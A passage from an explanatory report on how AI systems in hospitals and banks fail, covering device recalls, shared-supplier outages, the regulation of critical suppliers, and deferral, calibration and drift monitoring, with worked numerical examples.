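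*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls, involving 60 of 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 recalls, more than twice the 44 for delays or loss of function.

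Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a similar list of 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half more than 458 days after approval. The problems reported most often for recalled devices concerned how people used them (12 devices), their software (11) and their output (10). Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The estimates of how much each factor matters are very uncertain because there were so few recalls.

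Many of these recalls may have nothing to do with AI. The lists include whole machines that contain some AI, so a scanner recalled for an electrical fault counts as a recalled AI device. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products.

The counts also miss many failures. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, and an AI service that goes down for an afternoon may never lead to a recall. The FDA's list generally doesn't cover tools that only draft notes. A low number of recalls is therefore poor evidence that clinical AI rarely fails. AHRQ advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event and to add AI categories to their incident reports, which would give researchers more data.

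### How a wrong entry spreads

When a digital system gives a wrong answer, staff can carry on working and pass the mistake along, whereas a missing answer would hold them up. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that her late husband took warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. An AI tool that writes up the conversation records that she takes it herself, and the doctor signs the note without noticing the error.

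When she goes into hospital a week later, a junior doctor copies the drug from the note into her orders. A clerk enters a billing code for long-term use of blood thinners and sends it to her insurer. A surgeon postpones her hip operation because of the risk of bleeding. The AI tool then summarises her earlier notes and repeats the error. A careful doctor who checks the summary against the orders, the billing code and the surgeon's letter will find that they all agree, because they all come from the same mistake.

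Staff who treat a patient later may not repeat a check that they assume somebody has already done. In one study in the review by Straw and colleagues, if staff missed an allergy when they admitted a patient during a cyber-attack, ward staff were unlikely to discover it. The hospital staff had lost their electronic records, so the finding may not apply to normal conditions. However, AI-written notes could also encourage staff to assume that a check has been done.

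An outage can also leave errors in hospital records. The review describes laboratory staff who found more specimens with incorrect names or case numbers during an attack, and clinicians who had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. When staff later type their paper notes into the restored system, they may make such mistakes permanent.

Wrong output is also harder to repair than an outage. After the outage in the radiology example, the department knows which 24 scans it has to read. Suppose instead that a faulty update makes a note-writing tool introduce a serious error into 1% of its notes. If the tool writes 400 notes a day and someone notices after ten days, 40 of the 4,000 notes are dangerous, and the hospital doesn't know which. Switching off the tool prevents new errors but doesn't correct the old ones. Staff have to check all 4,000 notes unless they can narrow the search, and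 then trace each error into the orders, letters and codes that people based on it. They can do this much faster if the record shows which text the AI wrote and where later entries came from. They also have to contact anyone outside the hospital who received the error, such as the insurer that now lists the patient as taking warfarin.

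## What happens when many banks and hospitals rely on the same supplier?

During the San Diego ransomware attack, patients could go to neighbouring hospitals because the computers there still worked. If every hospital in the county had relied on one laboratory company and that company had failed, there would have been nowhere nearby to send them. This would have been a *common-cause failure*, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw. In a *cascade*, one failure causes the next, as when patients from the attacked hospitals crowded nearby emergency departments.

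Spare beds can slow a cascade, but they can't replace blood tests that every hospital has lost at once. Such a common-cause failure also defeats plans for institutions to help each other. Breeden suggests that one bank could take over another's basic functions, which would work only if the bank taking over doesn't use the failed supplier.

### Ten banks and one supplier

In an invented example, ten banks each use an outside AI model to screen payments, and each bank loses its model on 1% of days. If every bank has its own supplier and the suppliers fail independently, the chance that exactly five banks lose their models on the same day is

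252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.000000024

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five banks out of ten. Adding the chances for six to ten banks hardly changes the total, which is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten banks use one supplier, the chance is 1 in 100, and on those days all ten lose their models.

Banks usually share some, but not all, of their technology. Suppose the ten banks have separate suppliers, but one cloud company hosts all of them and causes a tenth of each bank's outages.

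| | Separate suppliers | Separate suppliers, one cloud | One supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages a year, all banks added together | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Days a year when at least one bank is affected | 35 | 32 | 4 |
| How often five or more banks fail together | Once in over 100,000 years | Once in about 3 years | Nearly 4 times a year |

The average number of outages is the same in every column, but outages do more harm when they happen at the same time. If one bank can't process payments, many customers can pay with a card from another bank, but they can't if all ten banks stop. The middle column also shows that even a small shared part can make a practically impossible event one that a bank manager should expect to see several times in a career.

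Each bank may still be right to choose the shared supplier. If that supplier is better run than the others and fails on only 0.2% of days, the ten banks together have about seven outages a year instead of 37. But all ten fail at once about every 16 months. A bank that compares suppliers notices only that its own service has improved. Shelby makes this argument about the few companies that supply the most capable AI models, saying that individually reasonable choices create a shared weakness that no single firm can see or remove.

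### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted websites and apps around the world. The outage affected many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which belong to the same British group, were among those who reported problems.

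Amazon traced the fault to the software that updates the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Amazon ran several copies of this software so that one could fail safely. One copy fell behind and replaced a new version of the address entry with an old one. Another then deleted the old version as out of date, which left the entry blank. The database still existed, but other programs couldn't find it.

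Amazon divides its data centres in the region into separate groups, so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't stop the rest. The separation didn't help, because all the groups depended on the same address entry. The software was conventional automation, not AI, but a bank whose fraud model needed that database would have been unable to use the model, however accurate it was.

### A model withdrawn from everyone

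A supplier can also lose the right to provide a model that works well. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic lost this right for two of its models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a few organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Anthropic then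 trained a filter to block the bypass and restored access in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July.

Running the model in a second data centre would not have protected a bank, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. The interruption lasted up to 19 days, far longer than a fallback designed for a few hours can cope with. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few banks or hospitals can have built an essential service on it. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly a model can become unavailable than of how much damage its loss would do. If a hospital had used the model for a year and stopped training staff to work without it, the order would have disrupted its work much more.

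Customers outside the United States also have reason to worry because they have little influence over American export policy. A British parliamentary committee argued that the restrictions showed how foreign powers could remove access to key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The committee was concerned about scientific research, but a British hospital that uses an American model faces the same risk.

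### The PHP patches of October 2026

Organisations can also share a weakness without sharing a supplier. Many websites run on PHP, a free programming language. On 21 October 2026 organisations around the world rushed to fix serious flaws that researchers had found in it with the help of AI. The American cyber-security agency urged them to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could, according to International Business Times UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* Banks, airlines, telecommunications companies and government services were among those affected.

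An organisation that followed this advice might have to cause an outage deliberately to prevent a break-in. The disruption seems to have been modest. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, describes "some limited outages and service delays".

Engineers normally install an update on a few machines first and wait to see whether anything breaks. CrowdStrike's faulty update would have done far less damage if the company had released it this way. But once a fix is published, attackers can use it to find the flaw it repairs. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports that Google warned in November that attackers were using AI to scan software updates, work out which flaw each one repaired and build an attack on it. A bank that spends a week testing a fix on a few machines may therefore leave the rest open to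 attack in the meantime.

FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that the US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which coordinates how flaws are found and how fixes are checked and distributed. Central checking could spare each bank some of the work. But if many banks rely on the same check and it misses a fault in a fix, they will all install that fix.

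### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had outages within six days of each other the following month.

| Organisation | Date | What happened | Cause the organisation gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | Email, Teams and the Copilot assistant failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | All US flights stayed on the ground for over four hours | Too much data and instability after the installation of a new router |
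| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Customers' transactions were late | A software bug |
| Apple | 17 November | The App Store and other services stopped | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | A classified internal network went down | Scheduled routine maintenance |

United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott had technical trouble in the same week. Microsoft's failure was the clearest case of a single fault causing widespread problems. One defect left more than 80% of the gateway servers for its office software unresponsive, according to PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment*. Every customer that used Microsoft for email was exposed to the failure.

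There is little evidence that AI caused the outages. Microsoft said that "AI / agents" were not responsible, and the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the FAA's new AI tool had played no part. Both had an interest in saying so, and four days after the flights stopped Duffy admitted that the root cause still wasn't clear. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber-forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how organisations that didn't know the cause could already rule out a cyber-attack. The same question applies to AI, so the denials might be wrong, but that is no reason to think that AI was responsible.

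It is more plausible that the rush to fix flaws found by AI contributed to the outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart after the PHP fixes. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance, which could have included installing those fixes. The evidence is much weaker for the other outages. Microsoft's defect dated from a change in July, so the PHP fixes in October can't have introduced it. Microsoft didn't say what the July change was for, so it might have been meant to fix some other flaw. Apple didn't say what its update was for, either.

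PYMNTS says the incidents it covered, at Microsoft, the FAA and JPMorgan, were unrelated. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable" and pointed to something shared, such as a supplier, an update or AI. Whether coincidence is improbable depends on how often such outages normally happen, and Marlin gave no figure for that. Suppose outages at 300 organisations would make national news, and each organisation has a serious one every two years. Six or more would then fall in the same week by chance about once every 14 weeks. If each had one only every ten years, that would happen about once every 32,000 weeks. Journalists may also have reported faults that they would have ignored in another week, such as the trouble with signing in to Marriott's website.

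Even if the outages had separate causes, their timing may not be a coincidence. If every organisation installs more urgent updates, each has more chances to break something. In the example where each organisation has an outage every two years, doubling that rate would mean about half of all weeks had six or more outages, even if no two organisations had the same fault. Investigators who looked only for a shared defect would miss this, so they would also need to know how many changes each organisation had made that month and how much time it had allowed for testing them.

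### Regulating critical suppliers

Bank regulators have traditionally supervised banks, not the companies that sell them software. Even if ten banks each report that they have checked the same supplier, the regulator may know little about that supplier. Britain and the European Union have therefore given financial regulators some direct oversight of important suppliers.

In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a *critical third party* if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no companies for 18 months. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). The first four designations, of subsidiaries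 of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, oversee these companies jointly. They can demand information, assess a supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules for suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* adds that suppliers must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents.

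These powers apply only to services that matter to the whole financial sector. A hospital that uses the same cloud company is not entitled to protection under them, though it may benefit if the company fixes a weakness that affects all its customers. Banks are still responsible for their own contingency plans, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) makes clear.

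It is too early to know how well the oversight works. On its second day, an MP asked whether the Bank of England had the expertise to hold these companies' systems to account, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Nathanaël Benjamin, an executive director at the Bank, replied that the PRA had entire divisions of specialists in operational resilience, but he did not say how many of them understood AI models.

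The EU has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). European regulators had designated 19 critical providers by July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. Their original list, published in November 2025, also had 19 names, including the big cloud companies, Bloomberg, and several telecommunications and consulting firms, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

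None of the nine suppliers designated in Britain is a specialist AI developer either, so OpenAI and Anthropic are outside the regime. It is less clear whether the regime covers AI models sold by the designated cloud companies. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* names the four companies designated in July, but doesn't specify which of their services the regulators oversee.

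The Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as critical third parties as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. One argument for waiting is that designation requires a threat to financial stability, and British firms have so far kept advanced AI mostly out of their core decisions. Waiting is risky, however, because banks could come to depend on an AI model much faster than they did on cloud companies, which regulators were slow to designate even after years of dependence.

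Designation would probably not have prevented the withdrawal in June, because a British regulator can't cancel an American export order. But the regulator could ask the supplier to plan for such an order, for example by keeping an older model ready for its customers.

### Is a second supplier worth the cost?

A bank can also reduce its dependence by preparing to use another supplier. Shelby sorts AI components by how easily a firm could do without them. A component is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model with acceptable time and effort. It is *degradable* if fixed rules or staff could provide a reduced service, and *irreducible* if the service would stop without it. A component can become irreducible even if the model doesn't change. For example, a bank that replaces its old transaction-monitoring rules with a machine-learning model and then deletes the rules can no longer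 fall back on them.

He also recommends adding up everything that depends on one supplier. A bank might use the same company's model to answer customers, help office staff and read the documents of new clients. The bank could manage for a day without any one of these uses, but might not have enough staff to replace all three at once.

Shelby suggests putting a layer of software between the bank's programs and the model, so that engineers can change supplier without rewriting everything. This solves the problem of connecting to a new model, but doesn't ensure that the new model gives the same answers as the old one. As the two versions of Epic's sepsis model showed, a threshold that suits one model may be badly wrong for another. The bank has to test both models on its own cases, and repeat the tests whenever either supplier releases a new version.

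That work is expensive, and it is hardest to justify when the main supplier is reliable. Suppose a day without the model costs a bank £1 million, and keeping a second supplier ready costs £2 million a year. If the main supplier fails on 1% of days, the bank loses about £3.7 million a year, so the backup is worth buying. If it fails on 0.1% of days, the bank loses about £365,000 a year, and the backup costs more than it saves. If every bank using that supplier reaches this conclusion, none of them will have a backup when it fails. The calculation also leaves out the harm to people who don't use the bank, such as a shopkeeper whose customers can't pay.

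The payments company Form3 says it runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments can continue if one has trouble, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. With this design, every cloud handles real payments every day, so engineers would notice a broken connection before they needed it in an emergency.

A second supplier gives much less protection if it shares something with the first. Two independent suppliers that each fail on 1% of days fail together on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If both run on the same cloud, which causes a tenth of each one's outages, the chance of losing both on a given day is

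0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

or about once every two and a half years. The bank pays for two suppliers either way, and may not know that they use the same cloud unless it asks.

Different suppliers may also depend on the same government. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request around the time of the order to Anthropic. A European bank that used Anthropic's models and kept OpenAI's as a backup would have two suppliers, but both would be subject to American export controls.

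If many banks choose the same backup, they can also overload it. Suppose one supplier normally handles 80% of the banks' requests and another handles 20%. If the larger one fails, the smaller one receives five times its usual load and may fail too. The outage would then have started as a common-cause failure and become a cascade, as when patients crowded into neighboring hospitals in San Diego. Suppliers can prevent this by reserving capacity, but someone has to pay for computers that are idle most of the year.

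A second model helps even less when the first gives a wrong answer. Developers train many language models on overlapping collections of public text, so one false article can reach several models. Models can also share mistakes that nobody planted. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first will therefore miss some errors because both models make the same mistake.

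Fixed rules that run on the bank's own computers don't depend on a language model's training text, its supplier's cloud or an export licence. But they are less accurate, and in the earlier example of a fraud model they sent analysts ten times as many cases.

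## How can a system tell that it should stop or hand over?

A bank that keeps fixed rules as a fallback still has to know when to switch to them. It may need to switch for one payment that is hard to judge, or for every payment because its AI model has gone wrong. The model's confidence can help identify hard payments, but it is a poor guide to whether the model has gone wrong, since a faulty model can be just as confident as before.

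### When to pass on a single case

In *deferral*, a model declines to decide a case and passes it to a person or another system. C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when this is worth the cost. Suppose that a wrong decision costs *c*, a review costs *d*, and the reviewer is always right. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, letting it decide costs (1 − *p*) × *c* on average. The bank saves money by deferring when this is more than *d*, which means when

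p < 1 − d ÷ c

If an error costs £500 and a review costs £25, the confidence threshold for handing over is 95%. At 90% confidence, letting the model decide would cost £50 on average, twice the price of a review. The bank only needs to know which side of the threshold a case is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Confidences of 96% and 99.9% therefore lead to the same decision.

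Missing a real problem and raising a false alarm often have different costs. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) puts the cost of a wrongly declined payment at one-tenth of a fraud loss. If a missed fraud costs £500, a wrongly blocked payment £50 and a review £25, the bank should let a payment through when the chance of fraud is below 5%, block it when the chance is above 50%, and review it in between.

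### Calibration

Chow's rule works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose a model assigns 97% confidence to a group of cases but gets only 85% of them right. The bank lets it decide because 97% is above the threshold, but the mistakes cost an average of £75 a case, three times the price of a review. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off.

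Developers often measure the problem with the *expected calibration error*. They sort cases into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases. If the group above contains 600 cases, and the model is 80% confident and 78% accurate on another 400, the error is

(600 × 12 + 400 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 8 percentage points

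A language model can simply state its confidence as a number. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested this on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the right answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". (The table leaves out a fifth model, Llama-3, because its published figures contradict each other.)

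| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Chose "insufficient information" once the right answer was gone | Wrong with confidence above 80% once the right answer was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 83% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 78% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 71% | 37% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 50% | 24% | 76% |

Half of Mistral-7B's answers were wrong, but a hospital that applied a 95% confidence threshold to the model would defer very few answers. GPT-5 was well calibrated on the ordinary questions. It chose the "insufficient information" option less often than GPT-4o, but its average confidence fell to 69% when the right answer was missing. A hospital that deferred every answer with confidence of 80% or less would therefore have accepted fewer than half as many wrong answers from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o. Warning the two models that clinical details might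 be missing lowered each one's confidence by only about one percentage point.

The second test is somewhat unfair because each question still contained all the necessary facts and lacked only the right option. Models may behave differently when a real patient's test result is missing, and all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Still, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found a similar weakness when models answered questions about medical images. Every model it tested, from three families, was overconfident, and larger models were no better.

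Developers can also estimate uncertainty without asking the model for a number. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) combines the prescriptions a model recommends under several versions of its prompt and uses how much they agree to decide when to defer.

### Deferring the least certain cases

A model's confidence may be wrong as a percentage but still rank cases correctly by how likely the model is to be right. In *selective prediction*, a hospital hands the cases with the lowest confidence to a person and measures the model's error rate on the rest. The share of cases that the model still decides is its *coverage*. Plotting the error rate against coverage shows how much accuracy the hospital gains from each extra review.

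Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the hospital defers the 100 cases in which the model is least confident. If the deferred cases contain 50 of the errors, the error rate among the rest falls from 10% to 5.6%. If they contain only ten, the rate stays at 10%, which is no better than deferring cases at random. If they contain two, the rate rises to 10.9%, because the model was right in 98 of the 100 cases sent for review.

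*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found that deferral can make results look worse in intensive care. It tested models that predict 25 conditions from health records and chest X-rays. The best standard model had an average AUC of 0.739 on all patients, but only 0.705 when averaged over different levels of deferral. Training that gave rare conditions more weight raised the deferral average to 0.764, though the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant.

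The researchers blame overconfidence about rare conditions, but their main evidence is a calibration measure that includes only patients who turned out to have the condition. A perfectly calibrated model that gave each patient a 5% chance of a rare condition would also score very badly on that measure.

The AUC may also fall because deferral sensibly passes the patients with the highest scores to a doctor. When a condition is rare, the model's scores are mostly low, so it is least certain about these patients. The remaining patients with the condition have low scores, which reduces the AUC. A hospital should therefore also count the errors its doctors and the model make together.

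That study did not test dataset shift, which seems to make deferral less effective. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested models on artificially altered data and on cancer images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. As the shift increased, deferral became worse at separating easy cases from hard ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same with satellite images. The gain in accuracy from deferring the least confident 10% of predictions fell to zero as the images became more degraded, and the most overconfident models did worse with deferral than without it. Satellite images are very different from medical or banking data, but any model that defers only when its confidence is low will fail to defer new mistakes if it is confident about them.

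### Learning to defer and conformal prediction

Chow's rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability *h*, the threshold becomes *h* − *d* ÷ *c*, so a reviewer who is right 97% of the time lowers it from 95% to 92%. In *learning to defer*, developers train the system on the staff's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it can estimate who is likely to do better on each case. A hospital's radiologists may be much better than its AI at reading X-rays of patients with metal implants, but worse at finding tiny growths. The system would then hand over implant cases even when it is fairly confident, and keep some growth cases when it is less confident. If the radiologists change, the hospital may have to retrain the system.

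*Conformal prediction* gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses that is guaranteed to have, for example, at least a 90% chance of containing the right one, even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated. To build these sets, a hospital takes 99 past cases that the developers did not use in training and notes the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis in each. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. If that is 15%, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%. Suppose the model gives a patient 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot. The set contains pneumonia and heart failure, and the hospital can defer the case because the set has more than one diagnosis.

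The guarantee requires new and past cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. Dataset shift breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all patients, including those the hospital defers. Among 1,000 patients, about 100 sets could miss the right diagnosis. If the hospital leaves to the model only the 500 patients whose sets contain a single diagnosis, and all the misses are among them, the model is wrong in 20% of those cases.

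### Monitoring the whole system

Because a model can be confidently wrong, the bank or hospital also has to look for changes across many cases. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends checking whether the incoming data have changed, whether more values are missing, whether the model's mix of outputs is drifting, and whether its probabilities are still calibrated. A check on inputs would immediately catch a change like the laboratory's switch of creatinine units.

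The same paper lists frequent overrides as a warning sign. If doctors rejected 5% of a tool's recommendations in spring and reject 20% in summer, the tool, the patients or the doctors have changed, and the hospital should find out which. A low override rate is less informative, since staff may have stopped checking the recommendations.

Comparing predictions with outcomes is the most direct check, but the outcomes may arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually degraded the data of a simulated mental-health model until the share of its positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. When outcomes arrived a month late, the detector never raised an alarm. This was almost inevitable because the test covered only about 33 days, but real outcomes in mental health can take a year. Monitoring the inputs did not help, because the occasional alerts came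 from random variation and were unrelated to the size of the change.

Other evidence on monitoring inputs is more encouraging. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* studied 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. A monitor that didn't need to know patients' outcomes detected data shifts caused by changes in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests. Retraining the model when the monitor detected a shift improved the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a large change in inputs can be harmless, as *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes, so an alarm should lead to an investigation before anyone retrains the model.

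### The population stability index

Banks commonly monitor inputs with the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares current applicants with those on whom the developers built the model. For each category, the analyst takes the current share *P* and the original share *q*, calculates

(P − q) × ln(P ÷ q)

and adds up the results. By convention, a total below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one.

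du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, simulated a lender whose applicants changed. At first 50% had no credit card from another provider, 30% had one, and the other 20% had more. Later the first two shares were 30% and 50%. The PSI is therefore

(0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) + (0.5 − 0.3) × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.20

This is near the top of the "small change" band, yet the applicants' average risk of default barely moved, from 9.92% to 9.69%, because they had also made fewer recent applications for credit. In another simulation, six characteristics each changed by about five percentage points. None of the six had a PSI above 0.03, but the average risk rose to 10.67%, or 75 more defaults in every 10,000 loans. The PSI measures how much the applicants have changed, not how much riskier they are or whether the model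 has forecast the new risk correctly.

The PSI can still save a lender a lot of time. In the earlier invented example, the share of self-employed borrowers grew by five percentage points a month, and the lender could not be confident that its forecasts were wrong until month 22. If 1% of the borrowers in the original data were self-employed, the PSI for employment type would be 0.07 in month 1, 0.22 in month 2 and 0.40 in month 3. The lender could then investigate the new borrowers in month 3, 19 months earlier. If the original data contained no self-employed borrowers, the formula would divide by zero and the index would be infinite, so analysts have to handle empty categories separately.

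### False alarms and delay

Random variation also raises the PSI. In the single-author preprint *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) monitored 14 characteristics for 30 days with an alarm threshold of 0.2. The underlying population never changed, so every alarm was false. There were alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300. If an analyst divides 50 cases into ten equal groups, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18, and a group that happens to be almost empty can push it much higher. A small hospital that copied a large bank's threshold could get an alarm every day.

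Chance can also hide a real change. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift that gave an average population stability index (PSI) just above 0.25, but the index was below 0.25 in 27.5% of the samples.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. For example, a hypothetical model handles 1,000 cases a day and normally defers 10% of them, so the daily number of deferrals is usually within about ten of 100. A mild shift then raises the daily average to 115.

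| Alarm if the model defers more than | Time between false alarms | Average time to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 110 cases | About a week | 1.5 days |
| 120 cases | About two months | 3.5 days |
| 130 cases | About three years | About 15 days |

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* shows a similar trade-off. One setting in its monitor controls how far a measure must move before triggering an alarm. Increasing this threshold from 3 to 4 roughly doubled the average detection time, from 18 batches of data to 35. At 5, the monitor missed one shift in five. As with Chow's rule, the choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. The paper recommends 3 for a fraud model, where a missed shift could mean unlawful discrimination, and 4 for a trading model, where a false alarm leads to an expensive review.

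The fraud example also shows why a bank should monitor groups of customers separately. The share of genuine payments that the model declined rose from 11.2% to 25.4% in one group and fell to 5.3% in the other. The overall share of payments declined stayed at 12.4%, so the monitor on that figure raised no alarm. However, rates for smaller groups vary more by chance, which makes real changes harder to detect.

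More sophisticated monitors don't always detect failures sooner. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests a monitor that checks whether a loan model still ranks borrowers correctly, even when total defaults look normal. Before the main evaluation, the researchers predicted that it would take at most half as long as the best existing method. For one kind of failure, it took a median of 45 months, while a simpler method that adds up small deviations took 16.

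A bank or hospital also has to tune the alarm on its own cases. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) monitored differences in accuracy between groups of simulated patients and found that an alarm threshold tuned on one set of patients did not transfer to another.

### When deferral overloads the staff

Suppose that staff can review 120 cases a day from the model in the last table. On a normal day they receive 100 and have time to spare. A severe shift then raises the share of deferred cases from 10% to 30%. Staff receive 300 cases a day, and the queue grows by

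300 − 120 = 180 cases a day

After five days, 900 cases are waiting, and a new one waits 7.5 days. If engineers then repair the model and deferrals return to 100 a day, staff can clear only 20 cases a day from the backlog, so clearing it takes another 45 days. An attacker could cause the same overload by submitting many cases on which the model's confidence is low.

Researchers have begun to consider the queue for human review when deciding whether a system should defer a case. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which studies the moderation of online posts, argues that rules that ignore congestion are inefficient and proposes one that weighs the delay each new case causes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) proves that, in its model, the cost of deferring one more case never falls as the queue grows. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*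 (2024) points out that balancing the workload over a month is different from balancing it daily, so limits also have to match the working day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for changes in reviewers' performance as their workload builds up.

If each day of waiting costs the bank £10, a wait of 7.5 days raises the cost of a review from £25 to £100. Under Chow's rule, the confidence threshold for the model to decide a case itself then falls from 95% to 80%, so it decides many cases that it would have deferred a week earlier. This shortens the queue, but the bank relies more on the model's confidence just after a shift has made that confidence less trustworthy. A fixed limit of 120 reviews a day has the same drawback, because the model would have to decide the other 180 uncertain cases itself.

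The jump in deferrals is at least easy to detect. If cases arrive evenly over a ten-hour day, the model would defer about 30 in the first hour instead of ten, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The bank could stop the whole system if deferrals stay above 120 a day, since staff can't keep up with more than that.

This trigger would miss a shift that leaves the model confident, because the number of deferrals would stay normal. To find such errors, staff can check a random sample of the cases that the model decided itself. With 20 spare reviews a day, they would find about 15 errors in five days if the error rate in those cases had risen to 15%, compared with two at the earlier rate of 2%. This works for payments, where an analyst can often establish the truth within hours, but not for loans. It also uses the spare time that staff need when deferrals rise.

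Once an alarm has shown that the model is unreliable, the bank can't pass every case to the reviewers. They would receive 1,000 cases a day, more than eight times as many as they can handle.

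## What should an AI system do when it stops?

When a bank's model becomes unreliable, the bank has to stop it without losing its unfinished cases and find another way to decide new ones. How hard this is depends on what the model controls and which other systems rely on it.

### Four kinds of stop

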